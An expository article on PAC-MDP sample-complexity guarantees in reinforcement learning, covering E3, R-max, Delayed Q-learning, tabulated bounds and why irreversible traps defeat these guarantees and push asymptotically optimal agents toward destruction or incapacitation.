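# PAC-MDP: sample-complexity guarantees for reinforcement learning agents, and why traps break them

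## Learning by acting, and what a PAC-MDP guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment it does not know, sees what happens, and receives a numerical reward after each action. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Under a PAC-MDP guarantee, the agent will, with high probability, act noticeably worse than the best possible policy on only a limited number of steps, however long it runs. The name combines "probably approximately correct", a standard of success that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, with "Markov decision process", the usual mathematical model of an environment. Most of the basic theory was developed between 1998 and 2009 around two algorithms, E3 and R-max.

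### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. S is the number of states, and A is the number of actions in each state.

In a simple example, a machine is either sound or worn, and each day its operator can run it or repair it. Running a sound machine earns 1, and the machine becomes worn with probability 0.1. Running a worn machine earns 0.4, and the machine stays worn. A repair earns nothing that day, but the machine is sound the next morning.

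A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always run" or "run when sound, repair when worn". The value of a policy from a given state is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward t days away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 tomorrow is worth 0.9 today, and the agent in effect looks about 1/(1−γ) = 10 days ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1−γ).

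Starting from a worn machine, "always run" has a value of 4 and "repair when worn" has a value of 8.26. Starting from a sound one, the values are 7.16 and 9.17. Repairing when worn is therefore the optimal policy. If γ is only 0.3, so that later rewards count for little, running the worn machine forever is worth more (0.57) than repairing it (0.42).

An operator who knows all the probabilities can calculate this without running the machine. Learning is needed when the operator knows which states and actions exist and can always see the machine's current state, but does not know what the actions do.

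### Examples that arrive, and examples the agent has to fetch

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked when a program can learn to recognise a concept without being explicitly programmed to do so. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) sets out the modern version of the model. The learner receives objects drawn independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution, each with its correct label (dog, not a dog), and forms a rule for labelling new objects. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1−δ, the rule mislabels at most a fraction ε of new objects from the same distribution. The learner needs the allowance ε because some objects are too rare to appear in any reasonable sample, so its rule can only be approximately correct. It needs δ because a sample can, by bad luck, be thoroughly unrepresentative,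 so even approximate correctness is only probable.

Valiant illustrates the counting with an urn that holds k types of marbles. After 2h(k + ln h) draws, the probability is above 1 − 1/h that the types not yet drawn make up at most 1/h of the urn, whatever the proportions of the types. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws.

Drawing a marble doesn't change the urn, so the next one comes from the same distribution whatever the learner made of the last. Valiant's learner could also ask an oracle to classify any object, but asking didn't change the world either. An agent in an MDP acts on the world, and *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) points out that its actions help determine what information it gets. An operator who never repairs the machine can watch it for ten years and still not know what a repair does. The feedback is also less informative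 than a label, because the agent sees today's reward but needs to know the long-run value of what it did. The agent has no practice period before the test, so trying a repair costs a real day's earnings, and it has to cope with what Kakade calls its "youthful mistakes".

### Why random exploration is not enough

If an agent has to collect its own data, the simplest plan is to act at random for a while. With only one state, this works well enough. Jamieson notes in *Online Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Washington lecture, that an agent choosing among N actions can try each on the order of 1/ε² times and pick the best. With many states, the agent's difficulty is reaching the states where it has something to learn.

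The standard example is the combination lock, or key lock, a chain of ten states with four actions in each. One action moves the agent to the next state, and the other three send it back to the start. The correct action varies from state to state. Every reward is zero except for the correct action in the tenth state, which gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start.

An agent choosing at random needs ten right choices in a row, each with probability 1/4. Let E(n) be the expected number of steps until the first run of n right choices. The agent must first complete a run of n−1 and then take one more step, which returns it to the start with probability 3/4. So E(n) = E(n−1) + 1 + ¾E(n), which simplifies to E(n) = 4(E(n−1) + 1). The first three values are 4, 20 and 84, and E(10) is 1,398,100. Each state added to the chain makes the expected wait about four times longer.

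The lock is easy for an agent that remembers where each action led and keeps going back to try the ones it has not tried. In each state it makes at most three wrong attempts, and a wrong attempt in the i-th state takes i steps, counting the walk back. The total is at most 3 × 55 + 10 = 175 steps. An agent can't do much better than that. Langford uses the same kind of lock in *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs* to show that exploration must take a number of steps at least proportional to S times A times the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

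In practice people often compromise: the agent mostly takes the action that looks best so far and picks one at random some small fraction of the time. On the lock this barely helps. Until the first reward arrives no action looks better than any other, so the agent has nothing to prefer. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016)

 relays a proof by Whitehead from 1991 that Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run worth, needs a number of observations exponential in the length of the chain if it explores this way. The example chain in *Success Probability of Exploration* has a further snag, a small reward of 0.1 for stepping backward at the start, which gives the agent a reason to stay where it is.

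*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls the performance of such undirected exploration on the lock disastrous rather than merely suboptimal. In *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Langford also uses the gap between exponential and polynomial growth to separate strategies that fail on some MDPs from algorithms, such as E3, that work on all MDPs.

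### Counting the bad steps

No agent can know the combination in advance, so some bad steps are the price of learning. What one can ask is that their number stay in reasonable proportion to the size of the environment. Kakade turned this into a definition. Write s_t for the state the agent is in at step t, V_t(s_t) for the value, from that state, of the policy the agent is then following, and V*(s_t) for the best value any policy could achieve from there. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps t at which

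V_t(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε.

Suppose ε = 1 and an agent has settled on always running the machine. When the machine is worn, the agent's policy is worth 4 and the best policy is worth 8.26, so the step is bad. When the machine is sound, the agent takes the same action as the best policy, but the step is still bad because it is judged by the value of the agent's whole policy, which is 7.16 when 9.17 was possible. A worn machine stays worn until someone repairs it, so the bad steps never end and this agent's sample complexity is infinite.

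"Policy" here means the whole algorithm, including its memory at step t, so V_t reflects what the agent will learn later. An agent that runs the worn machine today but will repair it tomorrow, and every time it wears out after that, already has a policy worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 8.26 = 7.83. That is within 1 of the best, so today's step does not count as a bad one.

*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) bases the now standard definition on this count. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for every ε above 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, its sample complexity is, with probability at least 1−δ, less than some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ). An "efficient" PAC-MDP algorithm must also keep its memory and its computation per step within such a polynomial. The bound does not depend on the length of the run, so it allows the same number of bad steps in a billion steps as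 in a million.

The user chooses ε and δ. A step counts as bad if the agent's policy falls short of optimal by more than ε. The value δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, for example because a machine happened to stay in good condition for its first month and the agent overestimated its reliability. In that case, nothing limits the number of bad steps. Lowering either value raises the number of bad steps allowed, since the agent needs more data to meet the stricter demand.

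A large ε can make the guarantee nearly meaningless. In the ten-state lock with γ = 0.9, an agent that knows the combination collects a reward every ten steps, and the value of doing so from the first state is 0.59. If ε is 0.6, an agent that presses a wrong button forever and never leaves the first state makes no bad steps. In the tenth state, the same behaviour would fall 1.54 short of optimal, but the agent never gets there, and Kakade states explicitly that the guarantee covers only the states the agent visits.

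Strehl and colleagues also say plainly that the definition does not limit when the bad steps come or how bad they are. An agent may behave well for a million steps, then enter an unfamiliar part of the environment and take all its remaining allowed bad steps there. A step adds one to the count whether the agent's policy falls just over ε short of the optimal value or loses all of it, which can be as much as 1/(1−γ). Each comparison with the optimal policy starts from the agent's current state, so the count leaves out harm the agent has already done to its prospects.

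### Regret, and judging only the finished policy

The most common alternative is regret, which is the reward a reference policy, usually the best one, would have collected from the start, minus what the learner collected. Theorists often study it in episodes, where the agent plays K rounds of H steps and each round begins afresh. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives a full proof that worst-case regret must grow at least in proportion to √(H³SAK) if the transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) presents the first algorithm to match that rate up to a constant factor, once K is large enough. When regret grows with √K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and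 Auer, 2010) instead treats a single unbroken run, and its bound also depends on the diameter of the MDP, which is the average number of steps the best route takes between the two states furthest apart.

Regret bounds and PAC-MDP bounds guarantee different things. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives the example of drug treatment, where a regret bound does not distinguish a few severe complications from many mild side effects. An agent with optimal regret may keep making severe mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough, while an agent with a PAC guarantee may fall short by ε/2 in every episode and never improve. The paper also proves that no algorithm can guarantee both that expected regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes and that the number of bad episodes is finite for small ε. Low expected regret requires the agent to keep retrying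 every action in case its early samples misled it, but a finite number of bad episodes requires it to stop. The paper proposes Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of bad episodes for every ε at once and implies a regret bound that holds with high probability.

One can also ignore the learning period and judge only the final policy. The agent explores, stops and returns one policy, which must be within ε of the best with probability at least 1−δ. This is theLEARNING criterion closest to Valiant's model, and many writers call it PAC, which can be confusing. Jamieson's remark that low regret automatically yields a PAC algorithm is true in this sense, because the agent can return a policy picked at random from those it used while learning, but it is not true for the count of bad steps. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends guarantees of this kind for settings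 such as clinical trials, which cannot assign patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges. The recommendation is odd, because such a guarantee places no limit on harm done before the agent returns its policy.

An agent can produce a good policy more easily if it can start again. Fiechter's 1994 result, the first proof that polynomial learning of this kind is possible, applies to an agent with a reset, an action that returns it to a fixed starting state. Kakade's setting is harder because the agent learns from a single run of experience without resets. In Jamieson's version of the combination lock, a wrong action leads to a dead state the agent cannot leave, and it can try again only because the next episode puts it back at the beginning.

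## E3 and R-max: how the algorithms work and how many mistakes they make

An agent can do without a reset if it keeps track of which parts of its environment it has already learned. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) uses this idea in an algorithm called E3, for Explicit Explore or Exploit, first presented in 1998. The agent exploits when it uses what it has already learned to collect reward, and explores when it acts to learn more.

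### E3: a plan for reward and a plan for the unknown

E3 starts with no known states. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there and records the reward and the next state. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering. After m visits to a state, the agent has tried every action there often enough for the state to become known.

The agent uses its records to build a partial model, an MDP made of the known states plus one extra state that stands for all the others. Transitions between known states have the frequencies the agent has observed. Any transition out of the known states leads to the extra state, which gives no reward and has no exit.

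When the agent reaches a known state, it computes two plans on this model, each looking T steps ahead. The reward plan maximizes reward. The exploration plan ignores the real rewards and maximizes the chance of reaching the extra state. If the reward plan is worth nearly as much as the best policy in the real environment, the agent uses it. Otherwise it follows the exploration plan for T steps, and if it lands in an unknown state, it goes back to balanced wandering.

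Suppose the operator of the machine that is either sound or worn knows the sound state but not the worn one. Over a ten-day horizon with γ = 0.9, the reward plan is to run the machine. This plan is worth only 4.62 on the partial model, because the model gives no reward once the machine wears out. The best real policy is worth 6.02 over the same ten days, 1.40 more. If that gap is too large, the operator switches to the exploration plan, which is also to run the machine, since only running wears it out. This plan reaches the worn state within ten days with probability 0.65.

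Kearns and Singh's "explore or exploit" lemma guarantees that one of the two plans always works. Suppose the reward plan falls short of the best real value by more than α. The reward plan is the best there is on the partial model, so the best real policy must fall short by at least as much when the agent evaluates it there. But on the partial model that policy still earns everything it would earn on runs that stay among known states. The missing reward must come from runs that leave them. If no T-step run can earn more than G, then

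α < (reward from runs that leave) ≤ G × (probability of leaving),

so the policy leaves the known states with probability above α/G. The exploration plan does at least as well, because it maximises exactly this probability. For the machine, G is at most 10, so the lemma guarantees a chance of at least 0.14. The actual chance is much higher.

The operator cannot know 6.02 in advance. Kearns and Singh therefore give a version of E3 that checks the exploration plan first. If the plan's chance of reaching an unknown state is at least ε/(2G), the agent explores. Otherwise, the lemma guarantees that the reward plan is nearly optimal. The drawback is that the agent explores everything it can reach in a reasonable time before it tries to earn any reward. For practical use, Kearns and Singh suggest exploring with a probability that shrinks over time.

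### Why the total is polynomial

So far the argument has treated the observed frequencies as exact. The simulation lemma bounds the effect of errors in them. If every probability and reward in the model is within about (ε/(STG))² of the truth, then every policy's value on the model is within ε of its true value, including policies the agent has never tried. The lemma holds because transitions too rare to estimate well contribute almost nothing over T steps, and for the others a small absolute error is also a small relative error. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so m, the number of visits needed to each state, is about (STG/ε)⁴.

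Each state can account for at most m steps of balanced wandering before it becomes known. By the pigeonhole principle, some state must become known within S(m−1) + 1 such steps, and after S·m of them every state is known. Each attempt at exploration produces another wandering step with probability at least ε/(2G), so about S·m·G/ε attempts are enough, ignoring logarithms. Each attempt takes T steps, so the total is about T·S·m·G/ε steps, which is polynomial in every quantity involved.

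For ten states with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound comes to roughly 10²⁷ steps. Kearns and Singh acknowledge that bounds this large can't support a claim of practical relevance. They didn't seriously try to reduce them, and expected real implementations to do much better.

With discounted rewards, E3 stops once it has a good plan for collecting reward from its current state, and returns that plan. With undiscounted rewards, it keeps running, and its average reward approaches that of the best policy because the reward it collects later makes up for what it missed early on. Neither guarantee is quite a limit on the number of bad steps, a measure that Kakade introduced a year later.

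### R-max: one optimistic plan

R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaces E3's two plans with one. The agent starts with a complete but false model, in which every action in every state gives the highest possible reward and leads to a fictitious state that gives the same reward forever. The agent computes the best plan for this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the model's entry for that action and state with what it has observed, then computes a new plan.

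Suppose an operator has run the worn machine often enough to know that it pays 0.4 a day, but has made few or no repairs. Running it forever is worth 4. In the optimistic model a repair is worth 10, the most any policy could earn, so the operator repairs the machine. After enough repairs, the model reflects their real value, 8.26, which is still better than 4.

The agent's plan always either does well or leads to learning. The plan's value in the optimistic model is at least the optimal value in the real environment, because the model never gives a smaller reward than the environment does. The model and the environment differ only at unknown entries, those the agent has not yet learned. If the agent seldom reaches them, it earns about what the model predicts, which is near-optimal. If it earns much less, it must be reaching unknown entries fairly often. Brafman and Tennenholtz measure performance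 by average reward over T steps, and on that measure a shortfall of more than α means the agent reaches an unknown entry with probability at least α divided by the maximal reward.

R-max is simpler than E3 because the agent never chooses between exploring and exploiting, and never compares its plan with an optimal value it does not know. It does need to know the highest possible reward. Researchers had long used optimism as a rule of thumb, and Brafman and Tennenholtz formally justified it.

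R-max also works in zero-sum stochastic games. In each state of such a game, the agent and an adversary both choose actions, which together determine the rewards and the next state, and one player's gain is the other's loss. (An MDP is the special case in which the adversary has only one action.) E3 is hard to extend to these games because the agent can't calculate its chance of reaching unknown entries when an adversary may block it. An R-max agent doesn't need to calculate this, because if the adversary keeps it among known entries, where its model is accurate, it earns at least about as much as the best policy could have guaranteed.

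### Three conditions for a PAC-MDP guarantee

Strehl and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem about any algorithm that keeps an estimated value for each action in each state and always takes the action with the highest estimate. At every step, some state-action pairs count as known. The theorem has three conditions, which must hold together with probability at least 1−δ:

- **Optimism.** The agent's estimate of a state's value is never more than ε below the best value possible from there.
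- **Accuracy.** The estimate is never more than ε above what the agent's current policy would earn in an MDP that matches the real one on known pairs and pays the agent's own estimates on unknown ones.
- **A bounded number of surprises.** Over the whole run, the agent changes an estimate or tries an unknown pair at most ζ times.

The agent's policy is then within 4ε of optimal on all but about ζ/(ε(1−γ)²) steps, with probability at least 1−2δ.

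To see why, suppose a surprise is unlikely in the next 1/(1−γ) or so steps. Accuracy then means that the agent will earn roughly what it expects, and optimism means that it expects close to the best possible return. So its policy can be bad only when the chance of a surprise in that stretch is at least about ε(1−γ)/2. At most ζ surprises can occur, so there can be only about ζ/(ε(1−γ)) stretches in which one is this likely, each about 1/(1−γ) steps long.

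R-max satisfies the optimism condition because replacing unknown outcomes with the maximal reward can only raise values. It satisfies the accuracy condition if m, the number of tries that make a pair known, is large enough. About S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) tries are enough, where the factor S comes from estimating the probabilities of S possible next states. The agent can try each of the SA pairs at most m times before the pair becomes known, so ζ is at most SAm. Substituting these values into the general bound gives S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) for R-max.

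For S = 10, A = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that means ten million tries of each of the 40 state-action pairs and up to 1,000 bad steps per try, for a total of up to 4 × 10¹¹ bad steps. At one step a second, that many steps would take more than 12,000 years.

### Delayed Q-learning and the first lower bound

Strehl and colleagues apply the same theorem to Delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps no model of where actions lead. It stores a few counters and an estimated value for each state-action pair, and the estimates start at the highest possible value. After m new tries of a pair, it averages the rewards it received plus the discounted estimates for the states it reached. If the average is clearly below the old estimate, it lowers the estimate. Each change lowers an estimate by at least a fixed amount, and no estimate can fall below zero, so the number of changes is limited.

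The bound for Delayed Q-learning is SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸). It grows linearly with S, while the R-max bound grows with S², but it rises faster as ε shrinks or γ approaches 1. In the example it is 4 × 10¹³, a hundred times the R-max bound. With the same γ and ε, Delayed Q-learning has the lower bound only when there are more than 1,000 states.

To find out how many mistakes are unavoidable, Strehl and colleagues constructed a family of environments that resemble rows of slot machines. In each state, one action gives a reward of slightly more than 0.5. Every other action gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, except that one of them may give 1 slightly more often, which makes it the best choice. Telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, and the agent must do this for every action in every state. The resulting lower bound is (SA/ε²)·ln(S/δ), or about 21,000 steps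 in the example with δ = 0.05. The proof assumes that the agent chooses actions without randomness and changes its policy only in the state it has just visited, though Strehl and colleagues expected the result to hold without these assumptions.

### Closing the gap

The gap between 21,000 and 4 × 10¹¹ has narrowed from both sides. Szita and Szepesvári introduced MorMax, an algorithm whose bound has one fewer factor of S than R-max's, in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* (2010). R-max stops collecting data on an entry once it has learned it, so the proof requires estimates good enough for any values the next states might turn out to have. MorMax keeps collecting fresh batches, so each batch only has to be good enough for the values the agent is using at the time.

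Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, proved a bound of SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) under the assumption that each action in each state has at most two possible next states and that the agent knows in advance which states these are. The machine and the combination lock both meet this condition. Their algorithm acts as if the true MDP were the most favourable one consistent with its data. Without the assumption, their bound is larger by a factor of S.

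They also proved a lower bound of the same form, SA/(ε²(1−γ)³), for every possible policy. Their hard environment contains a waiting state, where the agent spends about 1/(1−γ) steps before it has to make a difficult choice. Its actions while waiting don't matter, but those steps can still count as mistakes if the agent is going to choose badly, because the definition applies to its whole policy.

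The best upper bound for discounted MDPs today appears to be the one Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020) proved for a variant of Q-learning in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors without the assumption about next states, but only when ε is small enough. They also prove a weaker bound that holds for every ε, with (1−γ)^5.5 in place of (1−γ)³. This improves on the (1−γ)⁷ in *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (2019), but Lattimore and Hutter's general bound is still lower in small environments. With γ = 0.9, the weaker bound from Zhang and colleagues is lower than Lattimore and Hutter's only above about 300 states.

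The last column of the table gives the number of bad steps for S = 10, A = 4, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. All the numbers leave out constants, and all except the 2009 lower bound also leave out logarithms.

| Result | Source | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning | Strehl and colleagues | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | 4 × 10¹³ |
| R-max | Strehl and colleagues | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 4 × 10¹¹ |
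| MorMax | Szita and Szepesvári | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) | 4 × 10⁹ |
| Q-learning variant, every ε | Zhang and colleagues | SA/(ε²(1−γ)^5.5) | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| Optimistic model, any MDP | Lattimore and Hutter | S²A/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Optimistic model, two next states | Lattimore and Hutter | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4 × 10⁶ |
| Q-learning variant, small ε only | Zhang and colleagues | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4 × 10⁶, if ε = 0.1 is small enough |
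| Lower bound, 2012 | Lattimore and Hutter | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4 × 10⁶ |
| Lower bound, 2009 | Strehl and colleagues | (SA/ε²)·ln(S/δ) | 21,000 |

Research on episodic MDPs faces a similar problem, called burn-in, in which an algorithm achieves the optimal rate only after it has collected a large amount of data. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removes burn-in with a rate that holds for every ε and any number of episodes. This does not settle the discounted case because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an episode can be near-optimal as a whole and still contain bad steps.

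### Very large state spaces

All of these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless for an agent that sees camera images or plays a complex board game. Recent work instead assumes that states resemble one another in ways the agent can exploit. In the simplest case, d known features describe each state and action, and both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Steier gives the number of episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy as about d³H⁴/ε², where H is the length of an episode. This number does not depend on how many states there are, but with ten features, ten steps per episode and ε = 0.1, it is still a billion.

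Broader theories replace d with quantities such as the Bellman rank or the Bellman–Eluder dimension, which roughly measure how many independent ways the agent's value estimates can be wrong. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) extends bounds on the number of bad episodes to such settings. These results all depend on the assumed structure being real. Steier warns that features taken from an arbitrary neural network generally won't satisfy the linear assumption, and that a bound calculated from them can give false confidence.

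### What the numbers are good for

The figure of 4 × 10¹¹ is an upper bound, not a forecast of how many mistakes R-max will make. It holds for every MDP of a given size, and the proof takes the pessimistic option at each step. A smaller upper bound also doesn't mean a better algorithm. Before 2010, the best bound for model-based methods grew with S², while the bound for Delayed Q-learning grew only with S. This suggested that learning a model of the environment inherently led to more mistakes than learning values directly, but Szita and Szepesvári showed that this was not a limitation of models.

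The bounds are more useful for showing how difficulty grows. They increase with powers of the horizon, 1/(1−γ), so doubling the horizon multiplies even the best possible bound by eight. The proofs also show which prior knowledge would help. Strehl and colleagues note that R-max's bound loses a factor of S if each action can lead to only a few states. The agent also has less to explore if it starts with good upper estimates of the values, because it can ignore actions whose estimates are already too low to be optimal.

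Anyone implementing R-max has to choose m, the number of tries after which an action counts as known. In the example, the theorem requires an m of about ten million. R-max may still work well with m set to a hundred, but the theorem no longer applies.

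## Why the guarantees fail when mistakes are permanent

A PAC-MDP bound measures each step against the best the agent can do from its current state, so it leaves out the lasting harm of earlier mistakes. This matters little if the agent can undo its mistakes. But some environments contain traps, which are states from which the agent can never again earn as much reward as it once could. An R-max agent can enter a trap and still meet its guarantee.

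### A two-state environment with a trap

In state 1, action a gives a reward of 0.9 and the agent stays where it is. Action b gives a reward of 0 and moves the agent to state 2, where every action gives 0 and the agent can never leave. With γ = 0.9, always choosing a from state 1 has a value of 0.9/(1−0.9) = 9, the highest of any policy.

R-max starts by assigning both actions a value of 10, the highest value any policy could have. If the agent breaks the tie by choosing b, it falls into the trap on its first step. If it chooses a, it repeats a until a becomes known. The estimated value of a is then 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9, because in the model the agent can still take b one step later. The estimate for b is still 10, so the agent takes b and spends the rest of its run in state 2.

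Other ways of exploring also lead the agent to take b. E3's balanced wandering makes it take b by its second step. An agent that prefers a but picks an action at random on one step in ten takes b after 20 steps on average.

When the R-max agent will choose a for k more steps and then b, its policy is worth 9(1−0.9^k), which is 9 × 0.9^k less than the best. At ε = 0.1, a step is bad if this shortfall exceeds 0.1. The shortfall is 0.108 for k = 42 and 0.097 for k = 43, so the bad steps are the step into the trap and at most the 42 before it. In state 2 every policy is worth 0, including the best one, so the agent makes no more bad steps. Its total is at most 43, while the R-max bound allows eight billion for an environment of this size.

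Undiscounted regret, meanwhile, grows by 0.9 a step forever. After a million steps in the trap, the agent is 900,000 behind a policy of always choosing a. A discounted total measured from the first step would hardly change either, since with γ = 0.9 a fall after 100 steps lowers it by only 0.0002.

### What E3 and R-max assume about recovery

This is consistent with the original papers. Kearns and Singh first develop E3 for environments in which the long-run average reward of any policy is the same from every starting state. The two-state environment breaks this assumption, because always choosing action a earns an average of 0.9 from state 1 and 0 from state 2.

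Near the end of their paper, they extend the results to such environments, with what they call a "small and necessary change" to the best performance one can expect. They give two versions. In one, the agent only has to reach a state for which it has a nearly optimal policy, as an agent in state 2 has done. In the other, its average reward must come close to what the best policy would earn from its worst starting state, which is 0 here. The result for discounted rewards needs no change because its benchmark was already the best value from the agent's current state.

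Brafman and Tennenholtz make the same choice for R-max. They define the value of a policy as the least it earns from any starting state, admit that this may seem to make learning too easy, and defend it as "the only reasonable choice". To explain why, they describe a trap, in which one action is right in some state and any other leads to a state with a very low value. An agent without prior knowledge can't guess the right action, and to learn it, the agent would have to try the alternatives and come back to compare them. They conclude that their results are "primarily interesting" where every state is reachable from every other.

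An environment with irreversible steps can still be harmless. In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, Dai (2022) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which can't be undone but is often what people want. Dai therefore defines an MDP as recoverable if the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state. The two-state environment is not recoverable, because the best averages from its states are 0.9 and 0.

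### Why no algorithm avoids every trap unaided

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that caution alone cannot solve this problem, using nearly the same environment and a copy in which the effects of a and b are swapped. Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which of the two it is in. If it chooses a with probability p, it falls into the trap immediately with probability 1−p in the original and p in the copy. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so in at least one of the two environments expected regret grows by at least 0.45 a step, whatever algorithm the agent uses. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which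 is which.

An agent that happens to start with a could stay with it, but then it would have no PAC-MDP guarantee. In a third environment, b gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every step. Taking b there is worth 10, so an agent that never takes it falls short by 1 on every step, and the bad steps never end. A PAC-MDP algorithm must therefore take b in this environment with probability at least 1−δ. Until it does, its observations are the same as in the environment with the trap, so it is just as likely to take b there. With δ = 0.05, any algorithm whose guarantee covers both environments has at least a 95% chance of falling into the trap.

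The difficulty arises because the agent must collect its own data. It can discover the trap only by falling into it, and after that it never again chooses between a and b. As Dai puts it, an agent cannot learn to behave well in states it cannot revisit. R-max does not correct its model after the fall, so b is still worth 10 in that model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theory requires about two million tries before b counts as known, and the agent has made one.

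Doing nothing, even when possible, is not a general solution either. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that sees a new situation in each round and either acts or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and doesn't reveal what acting would have given. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit and grows with the distance from situations the agent knows. Suppose every situation in a run of T rounds lies at distance T. If the agent ever acts, it may lose an amount proportional to T in a single round, and if it never acts, it may miss a reward of 1 in every round. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T.

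### Physical systems and the need to look ahead

The example is simple, with two states and an agent that knows nothing, but Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argued in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that environments without traps are the artificial ones. They criticized the assumption of ergodicity, which says that the agent can get from any state to any other, and noted that methods such as E3 and R-max tend to rely on it. They objected to its being presented as "a harmless technical assumption" because most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly.

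They tested this on grids whose squares had heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of neighbouring squares. A version of R-max adapted to favour moves that would reveal new squares got stuck before it had seen the whole map. In a second experiment, a simulation based on real elevation data had a rover explore a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. With ordinary exploration, the rover soon got stuck in a crater.

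Moldovan and Abbeel then restricted the rover to plans that let it return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability. When that probability was 98%, the rover removed 2.4 times as much uncertainty about the terrain as it did without the restriction. At 70%, it removed about 11 times as much. Deciding whether any such plan exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known, so they used a stricter condition that the agent can check quickly.

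The rover doesn't contradict the impossibility argument. It started with a rough height map and could measure slopes from a distance, so it could learn about a crater without driving into it. The agent in state 1 has no such information about b.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. It takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer, but R-max doesn't use such knowledge. According to the paper, methods that explore at random or treat untried actions optimistically "make no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations", and more coherent exploration could do even more harm than random actions.

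Systematic exploration makes the good bounds possible, but it can also lead an agent into a trap sooner. If the last correct action in the ten-state combination lock leads to a trap instead of a reward, an agent choosing at random takes about 1.4 million steps on average to fall in, while a systematic one takes at most 175.

Designers can sometimes block the dangerous actions. *Concrete Problems* gives the example of a robot helicopter programmed to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

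### Agents that must try everything

PAC-MDP guarantees apply to environments with a limited number of states, all of which the agent can recognise. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a related result for the much larger class of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, however many states they have.

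Their theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, with probability 1, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value from its current position shrinks to zero. The benchmark again depends on the agent's current position, so, in their words, "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally".

The theorem also requires the agent's true environment to satisfy the No Heaven Assumption. Rewards and scaled values lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's value must not approach 1, meaning that the agent never reaches a position where it gets almost the maximal reward forever. The two-state environment satisfies this because its best scaled value is 0.9.

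Under these conditions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible as long as the agent keeps returning to some recognisable kind of situation in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The agent will therefore end up either destroyed or unable to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

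The proof is an extended version of the argument about b. Suppose the agent tries some course of action seven times and never again. Another environment in the class matches everything the agent has seen, but in it an eighth try would bring maximal reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must make the eighth try, and by the same reasoning the ninth and every later one. If each try carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of surviving a thousand tries is about 0.00004, and its chance of surviving all of them is zero.

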